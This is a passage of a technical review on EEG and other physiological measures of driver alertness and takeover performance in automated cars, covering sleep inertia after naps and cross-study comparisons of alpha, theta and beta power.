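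Sheem and colleagues conclude instead that differences between individuals dominated performance. That fits their measure of how close drivers came to a collision, which varied widely for every hazard, but not their takeover times. The estimate of two thirds is uncertain because the printed figures don't quite agree with each other. The fastest quarter of takeovers should have been under 0.93 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with averages that all exceed 1.4 seconds.

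It is also unclear how much of the 91.4% reflects prediction from data recorded before the request. The paper describes the recording windows only as anchored to the takeover events. If they extend past the request, the watch may simply have recorded the driver's hand moving to the wheel.

### EEG beside heart rate and skin conductance

*Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditional Automation (Level 3) through Physiological Sensing* (Deng, Gluck and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Michigan and Clemson University recorded EEG together with other signals. It appears to be the same experiment as in the journal article *An analysis of physiological responses as indicators of driver takeover readiness*, which used fake alerts to help separate the effect of an alarm from that of driving. Despite its title, the 2024 report contains no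 prediction model, though the researchers planned to build one later.

Twenty people sat in a Level 3 simulator and either watched the road or did an easier (1-back) or harder (2-back) memory task on a tablet. They then received an alert for an obstacle ahead or a roadside police car, or a fake alert. Traffic density was 40 or 80 vehicles per mile. An EEG headset, skin conductance sensors on the finger and shoulder, and a heart rate sensor recorded their responses.

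The team reduced the EEG to two indices. One compares activity on the left and right sides of the front of the head, and they interpret it as engagement. The other is an index of mental workload. The report gives no formula for either, so its results cannot be translated into theta, alpha or beta. The averages during the takeover were:

| Task before the alert | Engagement index | Workload index | Heart rate (beats per minute) |
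| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching the road | 0.77 | 4.58 | 78.4 |
| 1-back | 0.67 | 4.62 | 81.1 |
| 2-back | 0.65 | 5.10 | 81.4 |

Engagement was significantly lower after both memory tasks than after watching the road, and workload was highest after 2-back, but the differences were tiny compared with the overall spread. Deng and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random value from one condition exceeds a random value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. The largest delta for either EEG index was 0.08. Ignoring ties, this means that a random value from the higher condition would exceed one from the other (1 + 0.08)/2 = 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For heart rate, the largest delta was 0.17, or about 59%. Differences between people account for much of the spread, so comparing each driver with their own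 baseline might have given clearer results.

Deng and colleagues then correlated all these measures with reaction time, maximum acceleration and time to collision. Skin conductance was related to reaction time and acceleration, and heart rate mainly to reaction time, but they conclude that no measure dominated. They do not single out either EEG index as useful. The type of event was more closely related to acceleration and time to collision than the memory task or traffic density was, partly because drivers had nothing to avoid after a fake alert.

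They recommend using all the measures in a future model because none was redundant. But a measure can be unrelated to the others and still be useless, and with 20 people, each added measure makes it easier for a model to fit chance patterns. The averages also come from data recorded during the takeover. If the correlations do too, they describe how the body responds while a driver regains control, and a faster heartbeat may result from a sudden manoeuvre rather than predict one.

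### What EEG would have to add to a camera

None of these experiments tested EEG and gaze in the same prediction model, and none included PERCLOS. The distraction experiment offers the nearest comparison, though an indirect one. With the same people in the training and test data, eye measures alone identified the type of distraction with about 93% accuracy, while heart and skin measures together reached about 85%. A model using the 25 best features from all these measures, 21 of them from the eyes, reached 96%. In the Michigan and Clemson experiment, the EEG indices did no better than heart rate and skin conductance. Neither result rules out a contribution from EEG, but both suggest that a camera should be the baseline for judging it.

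Most recent prediction research has used eye tracking. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used pupil size and the duration of fixations and eye movements in the five seconds before a Level 3 takeover to predict reaction time. *From prediction to prevention* (2026) combined workload estimated from eye tracking with driving style and traffic risk to predict the takeover times of 44 drivers on simulated slip roads. An earlier model in *Takeover quality prediction based on driver physiological state of different cognitive tasks* (2023) also included traffic risk, and predicted takeover quality for 30 drivers with 85% to 90% accuracy, depending on the time window.

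These percentages can't be fairly compared with Huang and Zhang's because the models predicted different outcomes, used different numbers of grades and received different information. Huang and Zhang cite a model that used other bodily signals and data on the driving environment and reached 84.3%, almost exactly their own figure, but it only had to separate good takeovers from bad, which is easier than sorting them into three grades.

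Cameras have weaknesses that EEG does not share. Sheem and colleagues cite work in which a system with an ordinary colour camera failed to find the driver's face in more than 90% of night-time frames, and in which gaze estimation errors rose sharply when drivers turned their heads by more than 45 degrees. Wan and colleagues recorded 168 takeovers from 42 people but could analyse only 108, from 27 people. This loss of 36% of the participants is larger than the 22% whose forehead channel failed in Oldenburg, although the reasons may be different. Eye measures also reveal little about someone who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. In the distraction experiment, the model correctly classified only about half of the undistracted periods in new drivers, and often classified the others as mental distraction. If EEG can add anything to eye measures, it is probably in detecting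 mental distraction.

Testing whether EEG improves predictions of takeover performance would require comparing three models of the same takeovers. The first would use only the hazard, the traffic and the time available. The second would add gaze, eye closure and heart rate, and the third would add band power. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) follows this approach without EEG, comparing a model based only on the driver's characteristics with versions that also include situation awareness or the driver's sense of spare capacity. For EEG, researchers would have to test every model on new people and report how many more poor takeovers the model with band power detects at the same false alarm rate.

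## Drivers woken from sleep by a takeover request

Researchers usually have to infer how alert a driver was before a takeover request, but a trained scorer can identify sleep in the EEG by fixed rules. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) let 24 people nap in a simulated automated car and then asked them to take over. After waking from anything deeper than light sleep, drivers had more delta, theta and alpha power, as expected with drowsiness. But their beta power and heart rate also rose, which many researchers would read as signs of high arousal.

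Drivers may not sleep in conditionally automated (Level 3) cars because they must stay able to respond to a takeover request. According to *The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving and User Preferences* (2026), drivers can sleep only at Levels 4 and 5, where the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

People may fall asleep at Level 3 anyway, as some did while supervising the car in NASA's simulators. In *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, Wörle and Metz (2023) had 30 people use a simulated Level 3 car for six drives and told them that German law requires the driver to stay alert enough to take back control. About half slept. The proportion would probably be lower in everyday use, because two of the drives were deliberately monotonous and one of those began at 6 a.m. after a short night. But most of those who said they would sleep in a real Level 3 car knew it was not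 allowed.

Drivers who have just been woken are known to have low alertness, so their EEG can also be used to check the usual interpretations of theta, alpha and beta power.

### Sleep stages and sleep inertia

To score sleep, an expert looks at the EEG in 30-second pieces and assigns each one to a stage:

- N1 is light sleep. Alpha fades and theta takes its place.
- N2 is stable sleep, which makes up about half of a normal night. It contains short bursts at 12 to 14 Hz and large single waves called K-complexes.
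- N3 is deep sleep, in which delta waves (0.5 to 4 Hz) dominate.

REM sleep is a further stage, in which the eyes move rapidly and dreams are vivid. It occurs mostly towards the end of the night, and nobody in the napping experiment woke from it.

Sleep inertia is the period of grogginess and poor performance after waking. It tends to be worst after N3 and somewhat milder after N2. A literature review for EASA, the European aviation safety agency, found reported durations from zero to 35 minutes. According to *The Inert Brain*, the EEG typically has more power from 1 to 9 Hz and less beta power for about the first ten minutes after waking. Most of that evidence comes from people who woke in a quiet laboratory with nothing urgent to do.

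### Naps of 20, 40 and 60 minutes

Tomzig and colleagues told participants to sleep no more than four hours the night before, and participants slept just over four on average. Each person came to the simulator in Würzburg on three evenings. When they switched on the automation, the seat reclined to 45 degrees and they tried to sleep. The takeover request came after 20, 40 or 60 minutes. On one of the evenings, participants also had a five-minute automated drive before the nap, with a podcast to keep them awake.

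When the car requested a takeover, the seat returned to upright, a warning tone sounded and a voice told the driver to take over. Drivers had 30 seconds before the car came to a standstill, which is three times the minimum normally required by UN Regulation No. 157. The road was straight and empty at first, and drivers then drove manually through a town for five to ten minutes. Takeovers lasted 16.4 seconds on average, but this figure appears to include the drives in which drivers were awake.

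The team compared drives by the participant's sleep stage in the last 30 seconds before the request. Participants were in N1 in ten drives, N2 in 34 and N3 in only three. They were awake in 20 of the nap drives and all 24 podcast drives. Five recordings were too noisy to score.

Tomzig and colleagues combined N2 and N3 because so few drives ended in deep sleep (N3). Of the 37 drives in this group, 34 ended in N2, so the results provide very little evidence about deep sleep. The team also couldn't assign drivers to a sleep stage. People may have slept more deeply on evenings when they were more tired, so tiredness before the nap could explain part of the difference.

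### Changes in the first minute

The team measured absolute power at O1 and O2, two electrodes at the back of the head, where earlier studies had found the clearest signs of sleep inertia. The table shows how much higher each measure was in drivers woken from N2 or N3 sleep than in drivers who were already awake. Each percentage is the team's estimated difference divided by the estimated level for awake drivers.

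| Measure | During the takeover | First 30 seconds of manual driving | Next 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delta | +89% | +34% | +18% (not significant) |
| Theta | +48% | +11% (not significant) | Not tested |
| Alpha | +56% | +29% | +17% (not significant) |
| Beta | +24% (not significant) | +29% | +15% (not significant) |
| Heart rate | Not tested | +9.5 beats per minute | +3.8 beats per minute (not significant) |

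Theta power was clearly higher only during the takeover, while delta and alpha power stayed higher for another 30 seconds. The team stopped testing each measure at its first non-significant result after the takeover. All the differences were still positive at that point, so brain activity may have taken longer than these times to return to normal.

After N1 sleep, no measure differed significantly from the awake drives, but with only ten awakenings this is weak evidence that there was no difference. Delta power during the takeover could have been anywhere from 19 µV²/Hz lower to 28 µV²/Hz higher than in awake drivers, so the data don't rule out a rise almost as large as the 31 µV²/Hz found after N2 or N3. The heart rate estimate is more precise, and a rise of more than about five beats per minute after N1 is unlikely.

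Drivers rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale just after taking over. Tomzig and colleagues tested whether each driver felt sleepier after the drives in which their EEG power was higher. The correlation was 0.48 for delta and 0.34 for alpha. It was 0.31 for theta, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and 0.19 for beta, which was not significant. These results fit a larger sleep-laboratory study by Stephan, Cataldi and colleagues (2025), *Cortical activity upon awakening from sleep reveals consistent spatio-temporal gradients*, in which 20 people felt sleepier when power from delta to alpha was high just after an alarm had woken them from non-REM sleep.

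Alpha and theta power both rose in absolute terms in a state of low alertness, but researchers who used relative power, with delta included in the total, could have reported that both fell. Multiplying each band's power per hertz by the width of the band gives a total during the takeover of about 185 µV² for awake drivers and 318 µV² for drivers woken from N2 or N3 sleep. Delta's share of that total rises from 65% to 72%. Theta, alpha and beta also gained power, but theta's share falls from 10.2% to 8.9%, alpha's from 8.0% to 7.3% and beta's from 16.9% to 12.2%.

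The 56% rise in alpha is also almost the same size as the difference between automated and manual driving in Oldenburg, where the drivers were awake and still spotted the hazards. The two experiments used different electrodes and comparisons, and drooping eyelids may have added to alpha in both. Still, it would be hard to tell from alpha alone which of these drivers had been asleep a few seconds earlier.

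### Stress, muscles or waking itself?

Tomzig and colleagues call the combination an "arousal paradox" and suggest that two processes ran in parallel. Sleep inertia raised slow EEG activity and made drivers feel sleepy. Drivers also noticed that they were thinking slowly when they had to act quickly. This mismatch caused stress, which raised their heart rate, and the effort to compensate raised beta power.

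The heart rate results give this some support. Heart rate after the takeover was higher in drives where the same person had more delta power (r = 0.38) or felt sleepier (r = 0.36). The alarm alone cannot explain the rise, because awake drivers heard the same one. But a sudden awakening raises heart rate even when the person has nothing to do, and this effect may be stronger after deeper sleep. The team acknowledges that separating the effect of waking from that of the takeover would have required awakenings without a takeover.

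The evidence for beta is weaker, as its correlation with heart rate was only 0.06. But this is not a fair test of the hypothesis, because the team compared beta during the takeover, when the difference between sleep stages was not significant, with heart rate in the 30 seconds afterwards. Correlating both over those 30 seconds would have been more informative.

Other studies make it plausible that beta power can rise in tired people who are making an effort. In *Prediction of drowsiness using EEG signals in young Indonesian drivers*, sleep-deprived drivers had more beta and theta power than an alert group, but the ratios between bands did not differ. In *Sleep Fragmentation Modulates the Neurophysiological Correlates of Cognitive Fatigue*, resting beta power increased after a demanding memory task when people had slept badly.

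Hilditch, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Reconfigurations in brain networks upon awakening from slow wave sleep*, found the reverse when they woke 11 people from deep sleep at night and gave them a reaction-time test two minutes later. Alpha and beta were lower than before sleep, while delta had not changed. Beta was still lower about half an hour after waking. So having a task to do is not enough to raise beta. However, a reaction test in dim light is much less stressful than taking control of a car, and two minutes may be too late to catch a change that lasted less than one minute in the simulator.

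Muscle activity is a simpler explanation for the rise in beta. Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*, compared recordings from six volunteers before and after a drug temporarily paralysed them. Muscle activity roughly doubled beta power on the scalp, and more than doubled it at electrodes far from the crown. Those volunteers were lying back with their heads supported, whereas the drivers in Würzburg had just sat up and taken the wheel, and the O1 and O2 electrodes are close to the neck muscles. Independent component analysis removed most of the contamination from beta in the paralysis study, which had more than 100 usable electrodes. Tomzig and colleagues had six electrodes and used the method to correct for eye movements.

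The team's data suggest that movement affected the signal. In awake drivers, beta power was 1.36 µV²/Hz during the takeover and 0.65 in the 30 seconds after it, and delta fell from 34 to 13. Sleep inertia cannot explain these drops, because these drivers had not just been asleep. The team acknowledges that warning sounds or movement may have raised delta and beta during the takeover, so it interprets only the differences between sleep stages. That precaution works if everyone moved in much the same way. But a driver woken from N2 sleep by an alarm may well brace their neck and grip the wheel harder than one who was listening to a podcast. If stress caused this, the stress hypothesis would be partly right, but beta would measure muscle tension rather than mental effort.

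Artefacts or noise also made band power unusable during the takeover in 13 of the 96 drives, and after it in four. These losses are unlikely to be random, because the drivers who moved most abruptly would be the most likely to lose data.

Waking itself could also have contributed. Stephan and colleagues recorded 1,073 awakenings and brief arousals with 256 electrodes. When people woke spontaneously from non-REM sleep, power rose briefly in every band, first in delta and theta, then in alpha, and in beta about six seconds after the first movement. The same sequence appeared in arousals without muscle activity, so it comes from the brain. This may explain part of the rise in the slower bands during the takeover. It explains the beta result less well, because beta differed significantly only after drivers took control, and most should have passed the six-second point before then.

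### Slow after light sleep, error-prone after deeper sleep

*Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same drives, found that drivers made more errors after waking from N2 or N3, and also when a larger part of the nap had been deep sleep. *Sleep inertia in automated driving* (Wörle, Metz and Baumann, 2021) likewise found worse takeovers after stable sleep. Tomzig and colleagues found no significant effect of nap length on errors or sleepiness, although takeover times increased with it. They therefore advise against copying aviation's 40-minute limit on pilots' naps.

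Takeover times, by contrast, were longer after N1 sleep but showed only a non-significant trend after N2 and N3. The team suspects that stress made drivers woken from deeper sleep take over sooner than they should have. The phone users in the Department for Transport study also took over quickly without being ready. But the N1 result is based on ten awakenings, and drivers with 30 seconds available may have chosen how fast to react.

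Band power matches neither pattern. After N1, drivers were slower and felt sleepier, yet power in every band was statistically indistinguishable from that in the awake drives. After N2 and N3, the differences in power were no longer significant 30 seconds into the manual drive, but the team counted errors over several minutes, most of them in town traffic. A monitor that classified drivers as fit once their band power looked normal might do so too early. This is an inference from group averages, because the team did not test whether the drivers with the most delta or beta power made the most errors.

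Drivers woken from sleep would benefit from more time to take over. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), nine people took over after naps in 33 simulator drives. They were under no time pressure and needed minutes. Fraunhofer researchers quoted in heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car* (2026) said a sleeping driver needs at least two minutes, compared with about ten seconds for one who is only resting with closed eyes.

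A car would have to tell these two drivers apart before it issues the request. EEG has an advantage over a camera here, because the last sleep stage predicted driving errors and a camera would show closed eyes in both cases. But the scorer in Würzburg identified N2 from the shape of individual waves, using half a minute of signal at a time, and average theta, alpha and beta power doesn't capture that shape.

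## Where the studies agree and disagree, band by band

Apart from the napping experiment, most of these studies compared people who were awake in both driving modes. Band power often shifted in different directions from one study to the next, which suggests that automation doesn't change everyone's brain activity in the same way.

Two papers from the University of Udine add results for beta. *Development of an EEG Headband for Stress Measurement on Driving Simulators* (Affanni, Aminosharieh Najafi and Guerci, 2022) compared manual driving with gentle and aggressive automated driving. *Driver Attention Assessment Using Physiological Measures from EEG, ECG, and EDA Signals* (Aminosharieh Najafi, Affanni and colleagues, 2023) tested a second group. Participants had no task during the automated drives.

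The table shows how each measure in the automated drive compared with manual driving. A dash means that the study reports no such comparison.

| Study | Automation | Setting, length of drive | People | Electrodes | Power | Alpha | Theta | Beta | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figalová and colleagues | Level 3 | Test track, 17 min | 22 | Fz | Relative | Higher | Lower | – | – |
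| Figalová and colleagues | Level 2 | Test track, 17 min | 22 | Fz | Relative | No difference | No difference | – | – |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Level 2 | Simulator, 60 min | 27 | P4 for alpha, Fz for the rest | Absolute | Higher | Higher | Higher | – |
| Flynn-Evans and colleagues | Level 2 | Simulator, 48 min | 55, in three experiments | Average of Fz, Cz, Pz, Oz | Absolute | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | – |
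| McDonnell and colleagues | Level 2 | Motorway, 20 min | 71 | Pz for alpha, Fz for theta | Absolute | No difference (5% lower in one analysis) | No difference | – | – |
| Strayer and colleagues | Level 2 | Motorway, 20 min | 30 | Pz for alpha, Fz for theta | Absolute | No difference | No difference | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Level not stated, driver monitored | Simulator, 60 min | 48, in four groups | Three parietal | Absolute | Higher late on an empty road (doubtful statistics) | – | – | – |
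| Affanni and colleagues | Gentle, no task | Moving simulator, 7–10 min | 10 | Six | Absolute | – | – | Lower at C3, O1 and O2 | – |
| Affanni and colleagues | Aggressive, no task | Moving simulator, 7–10 min | 10 | Six | Absolute | – | – | No difference | – |
| Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues, second group | No task | Moving simulator, 7 min | 17 | Six | Absolute | – | – | Lower | – |
| Jungbluth and colleagues | Level 3, easy tasks | Simulator, 5-second samples | 40 | Dry electrodes | Ratio only | – | – | – | Theta-alpha ratio lower in 65% of comparisons |

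### Alpha rises with time, but only sometimes with automation

The studies agree most clearly that alpha power rises over time. It rose over the hour in Oldenburg in both driving modes, and over the session when Figalová and colleagues tested their warning light. *Cerebral oscillatory activity during simulated driving using MEG* reports the same for 14 people, using magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields instead of its voltages. Their alpha power in the middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain, was higher in the last 20 minutes of an hour than near the start, both when they drove and when they only watched.

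Automation has a much less consistent effect on alpha, and differences in drive length cannot explain why. In the Oldenburg study, alpha was higher with automation from the first ten minutes, but the Utah team found no increase in 20 minutes and the NASA team found none in 48.

The driver's duty explains only some of the pattern. On the test track, alpha rose significantly only in the ride where participants could relax. But the drivers in Oldenburg, who had to supervise the car and watch for hazards, had the largest increase of all. Using a road or a simulator doesn't explain the differences either, since the NASA experiments took place in a simulator.

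The difficulty of the manual drive may matter more. Every result in the table is a difference from manual driving, so alpha can look high under automation because it was low when the person was steering. The Oldenburg drivers had to keep correcting for gusts of wind. The NASA participants drove on a quiet country road and the Utah participants on motorways, where steering takes less effort. Nilsson and colleagues note that bodily measures usually respond to load only within a certain range, so replacing an easy manual drive with automation might not change alpha.

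*Measuring Correlates of Mental Workload During Simulated Driving Using cEEGrid Electrodes* (Getzmann, Reiser and colleagues, 2021) provides mixed support for this explanation. When 127 people aged 68 to 77 drove a simulated route manually, alpha's share of total power was lower at junctions and roundabouts than on open road. But absolute alpha power, which the Oldenburg team measured, did not differ (p = .86). In a racing simulator, Li and colleagues found more alpha over visual areas in manual driving, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. A simple test would be to repeat the Oldenburg experiment with and without the wind.

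### Mind wandering

Mind wandering could explain several features of the alpha results. It can begin as soon as the car takes over the steering, which fits the immediate difference in Oldenburg. A driver whose thoughts drift for a few seconds at a time could still spot a parked car that stays in view for 3.5 seconds.

Evidence from outside automated driving supports the link between alpha and mind wandering. Scanlon et al. and Nilsson et al. both cite work by Compton et al. in which alpha was higher when people's minds wandered. Baldwin et al. found the same in manual driving.

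It is less clear that mind wandering could produce a difference as large as the one in Oldenburg. Suppose that alpha doubles whenever a driver's mind wanders, and that this happens 20% of the time in manual driving. Average alpha in the manual drive is then 1.2 times its level during full attention. If alpha is 55% higher in the automated drive, it is 1.2 × 1.55 = 1.86 times the full-attention level, so the driver's mind would have to wander 86% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with nearly 99% accuracy on the parked cars. Mind wandering could still account for part of the increase, along with eye closure.

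An extra mental task can raise alpha, as mind wandering can, so alpha alone may not distinguish a daydreaming driver from one doing arithmetic. Nilsson and colleagues cite a theory that widespread alpha across the brain helps maintain alertness, while a local drop in alpha helps a person attend to something specific. If that theory is right, more alpha doesn't always mean a less alert driver.

Baldwin and colleagues interrupted drivers at random moments to ask what they were thinking about, but none of the studies in the table did this. Doing it in both driving modes would show whether alpha is higher under automation even when drivers report that their minds are on the road.

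### Theta moves in both directions

Theta was lower under Level 3 automation on the test track, higher under Level 2 in Oldenburg and no different in the NASA and Utah studies. Changes over time also differed between studies. In Oldenburg, theta rose over the hour in both driving modes. But in the magnetoencephalography experiment, theta in the superior frontal gyrus, near the top of the forehead, was lower after 42 and 60 minutes of driving than after six. It did not change when people only watched.

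This could be because theta rises with both effort and drowsiness. A short, relaxed ride on a test track would lower theta by reducing effort, while an hour on a dark road would raise it by making the driver drowsy.

If this were the whole explanation, theta in Oldenburg should have started out lower in the automated drive and overtaken the manual drive as people tired. The published averages for the forehead channel show otherwise. In the first ten minutes, theta averaged −90.08 dB across both drives and −90.80 dB in the manual drive, so in the automated drive it must have been

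2 × (−90.08) − (−90.80) = −89.36 dB.

That is 1.44 dB, or 39%, higher than in the manual drive. The difference shrank to 21% in the fourth block and grew to 62% in the last. Drowsiness may have contributed to the late increase, but it does not explain the difference in the first ten minutes well, because no one had been driving for long.

*Psychophysiology of Monotonous Driving, Fatigue and Sleepiness in Train and Non-Professional Drivers* found mostly negative associations between theta and self-reported fatigue among train drivers, although the researchers had expected theta to be higher in people who felt more tired.

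Electrode position explains some of the conflict. *Investigating Established EEG Parameter During Real-World Driving* found no significant difference in theta between recordings made in a car and in a laboratory, but theta was about 75% stronger at Fz than at Cz or Pz. The NASA team's average over four electrodes could therefore have hidden a frontal change. In the Oldenburg study, the rise and fall in theta that the ear-and-forehead patch recorded during the manual drive also appeared at the cap's forehead electrodes, Fp1 and Fp2, but not at Fz. The difference probably comes from electrode location rather than sensor type.

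The test-track study is the only one in the table that found a fall in theta, and the only one that used relative power for single bands. Since alpha's share of power rose in the same rides, absolute theta may have changed little or not at all.

Fixed band limits can also misclassify alpha rhythms as theta. Alpha rhythms slow with age, so Getzmann and colleagues counted 7 to 10 Hz as alpha and 3 to 6 Hz as theta. With the usual limits, an older driver's alpha rhythm at 7.5 Hz would count as theta. The same would happen if drowsiness slightly slowed a younger driver's alpha rhythm from near 8 Hz.

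Older drivers may also have a weaker theta response. *Neurophysiological Characteristics Associated with Driving Abilities in Older Adults*, a scoping review, describes four simulator studies in which frontal theta changed less with driving demands in older people than in younger ones. In one study, on taking over from an automated car, the abnormality was greater in older people with cognitive impairment, who also reacted more slowly. Participants' average age was 26.6 in the Oldenburg study and 29 in the first Udine group, so those results may not apply to older drivers.

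### Beta and the two Udine experiments

The beta results appear to contradict each other directly. Frontal beta was higher with automation in the Oldenburg study, but beta at the back of the head was higher during manual driving in the Udine study.

In the first Udine experiment, ten people wore a virtual-reality headset and a six-electrode headband while sitting on a platform that moved with the simulated car. Each of the three drives covered 20 km of motorway with ten sets of roadworks, where barriers forced lane changes or narrowed the road. In the gentle automated drive, the researchers limited sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². In the aggressive one, only the car's physical limits restricted this acceleration, and the car passed very close to the barriers.

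At O2, an electrode at the right rear of the head, beta power averaged 5.4 µV² in the gentle automated drive, 8.3 in the aggressive automated drive and 8.7 in the manual drive. All ten people had higher beta power in the manual drive than in the gentle one. According to the abstract, beta was higher in manual driving than in both automated styles, but the difference between manual and aggressive driving was not significant at any electrode (p between .31 and .79).

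Affanni and colleagues say they used a paired test, but their p-values match a test that treats the three drives as coming from different people. A paired test of manual against gentle driving, using the individual participants' values listed in the paper, gives p = .002 at O2, .01 at C3 and .02 at O1. The evidence for a difference is therefore stronger than the published p-values indicate, at least at O2.

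The Udine and Oldenburg beta results conflict only at the front of the head. The Oldenburg team found a frontal increase, whereas in Udine beta at the two forehead electrodes did not differ significantly between manual and gentle automated driving (p = .52 and .47). The lower beta in Udine was over the middle and back of the head, where the Oldenburg team did not report beta.

Affanni and colleagues interpret beta as a sign of stress. Heart rate in the second group was also higher during manual driving, which gives this some support. But these 17 people always drove manually first, so they may have relaxed as the session went on.

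Muscle activity would explain the pattern across all three drives in the first experiment. People tense their neck and shoulders when they steer, or when a car they aren't controlling throws them from side to side. They can relax those muscles only in the gentle drive, which is the one with low beta. The O1 and O2 electrodes are close to the neck muscles, and a headset adds to the weight those muscles support.

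Beta at C3, above the part of the brain that controls the right hand, was higher in manual driving, which also suggests muscle activity. Steering should have lowered it, because beta rhythms there normally weaken while a person moves the hand. In one participant, beta at C4, on the other side of the head, was 31.6 µV² in the manual drive and 2.9 µV² in the gentle one, an elevenfold difference that is very unlikely to come from the brain alone.

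Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues estimate that muscle activity made up only about 2% of the signal, but this is a share of total power, most of which is at low frequencies. If beta made up 15% of the total and half of the muscle activity fell in that band, muscle would account for about 7% of beta. Even that seems too low, because muscle activity roughly doubled beta on the scalp in the paralysis experiment by Pope and colleagues. With six electrodes, independent component analysis can produce at most six components, and one that mixes brain and muscle activity may be labeled "brain".

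### Why a ratio can agree when its parts do not

Theta moved in opposite directions on the test track and in Oldenburg, yet the theta-alpha ratio would have fallen in both. On the track, theta's share fell and alpha's rose. In Oldenburg, theta at Fz rose by 0.55 dB and alpha by 1.91 dB, so the ratio changed by

0.55 − 1.91 = −1.36 dB,

a fall of 27%. The agreement therefore comes from alpha. Someone who read the ratio as a measure of effort would conclude that automation reduced effort in both studies, although the theta results differ.

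In patch recordings from the same people on the same simulated drives, theta rose by 1.14 dB and alpha by 1.24 dB, so the theta/alpha ratio fell by only 0.10 dB, or 2%. The choice of electrodes was enough to turn a large change into almost none.

The fatigue ratio, (theta + alpha)/beta, also obscures changes in the individual bands. Calculated from the group averages for the cap, it was only about 7% higher in the automated drive, although alpha rose by 55%. The ratio changed so little because beta, the denominator, also rose, and theta, the largest of the three, changed little.

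### Changes in the spectrum without a change in any rhythm

Band power can change without any change in a brain rhythm, although the comparison so far has treated the two as equivalent. An EEG spectrum consists of a smooth background, called aperiodic activity, and peaks where the brain is producing a rhythm. Band power includes both, so it also changes when the background changes.

A simple formula for the background is

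background power at frequency f = 6 · (10/f)^χ,

where the exponent χ sets how steeply power falls. Suppose χ is 1 and the driver has one rhythm, at 10 Hz, which adds 6 units to the background there. The table gives power at the middle of each band. In one column the background becomes steeper, with χ = 1.2, and in another it rises by 30% at every frequency. The alpha rhythm adds the same 6 units throughout.

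| Measure | At the start | Steeper background | Background 30% higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theta (6 Hz) | 10.0 | 11.1 (+11%) | 13.0 (+30%) |
| Alpha (10 Hz) | 12.0 | 12.0 (no change) | 13.8 (+15%) |
| Beta (20 Hz) | 3.0 | 2.6 (−13%) | 3.9 (+30%) |
| Theta/alpha | 0.83 | 0.92 (+11%) | 0.94 (+13%) |
| (Theta + alpha)/beta | 7.3 | 8.8 (+20%) | 6.9 (−6%) |

This driver has no theta rhythm, and the only rhythm present has not changed. With the steeper background, however, a researcher could report that theta had risen, that workload had increased according to the theta-alpha ratio, and that the driver was more fatigued.

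Such shifts are likely in driving studies. The background tends to steepen as people fall asleep, and muscle activity flattens it by adding power at high frequencies. Head and cable movement adds power at low frequencies. The example's 11% increase in theta is close to the 14% that Scanlon and colleagues found at Fz, so a modest change in slope could in principle produce a result of that size.

An analyst can separate the peaks in the spectrum from the background by fitting a smooth curve to the background and measuring how far each peak rises above it. The method needs enough clean data for the peaks to stand out, which is easier to get from a ten-minute block than from the few seconds around a takeover request.

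Getzmann and colleagues used relative power because they thought large fluctuations across all frequencies could hide smaller changes in alpha. That may be why they found an effect of the road on relative but not absolute alpha. But absolute theta was higher on the harder sections, which would have reduced alpha's share even if alpha had stayed constant. Dividing by total power doesn't separate the alpha rhythm from background activity, so their data fit either explanation.

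### Eyes, muscles and vibration in different driving modes

Automation changes how people blink, move and brace themselves, so the resulting EEG artefacts may be stronger in one driving mode than in the other. This can create a false difference between the modes, whereas artefacts that are equally strong in both make the comparison noisier.

In the first Udine group, each person's blink rate in manual driving averaged 57% of their rate in the automated drives. The second group also blinked less when driving manually, but the difference was significant in only one of two tests. Blinks add theta power, especially at electrodes near the eyes, so any blink signal left after cleaning the EEG would make theta look higher under automation.

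This fits the Oldenburg results, where theta was higher from the start of the automated drive and the difference was larger on the forehead (30%) than at Fz (14%).

A rough calculation shows how much blink activity would have to remain after cleaning. Let r be the share of theta in the automated drive that comes from leftover blinks. If people blink 57% as often in the manual drive, that contribution shrinks by 43%, so

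theta in automated driving / theta in manual driving = 1 / (1 − 0.43r).

Blinks would have to make up about 29% of forehead theta to explain a 14% difference in theta, and about 54% to explain a 30% difference. It seems unlikely that they made up more than half after cleaning, so they probably explain only part of the increase. The blink rates come from people wearing a virtual-reality headset, and the difference in blink rate may have been smaller in Oldenburg.

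Steering can instead add low-frequency power in manual driving, because it brings head turns, glances at mirrors and larger eye movements. In the study by Getzmann and colleagues, theta's share was highest in the types of situation where drivers also turned the wheel fastest, such as city traffic. Mental effort was probably higher there too, so its effect on theta is hard to separate from that of movement. Leftover artefacts could therefore raise theta in the automated drive in one study and in the manual drive in another, depending on whether blinks or movements contribute more.

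Vibration mainly complicates comparisons between roads and simulators. In *Investigating Established EEG Parameter During Real-World Driving*, automatic cleaning rejected 28.9% of the segments recorded in the car and 14.1% of those recorded in the laboratory. (The paper reports p = .08 for this difference, but its t-statistic implies .008.) Within a study, the effects of vibration should largely cancel out between manual and automated driving if the car follows the same path at the same speed in both, as it did on the test track, but not if the automated car drives in a different style from the person, as in the aggressive drive in Udine.

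Cleaning the EEG data can itself introduce a difference between drives. Flynn-Evans and colleagues at NASA removed an average of 16.5% of the data to eliminate eye movements, but the standard deviation was 13.9 percentage points, so some people lost far more data than others. They expected eye movements to differ between the two drives, yet they give a single figure for the data removed from both. If one drive lost more data, or lost it at different times, the remaining recordings may not represent the two drives equally well.

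### Repeatable in a group, unreliable in one driver

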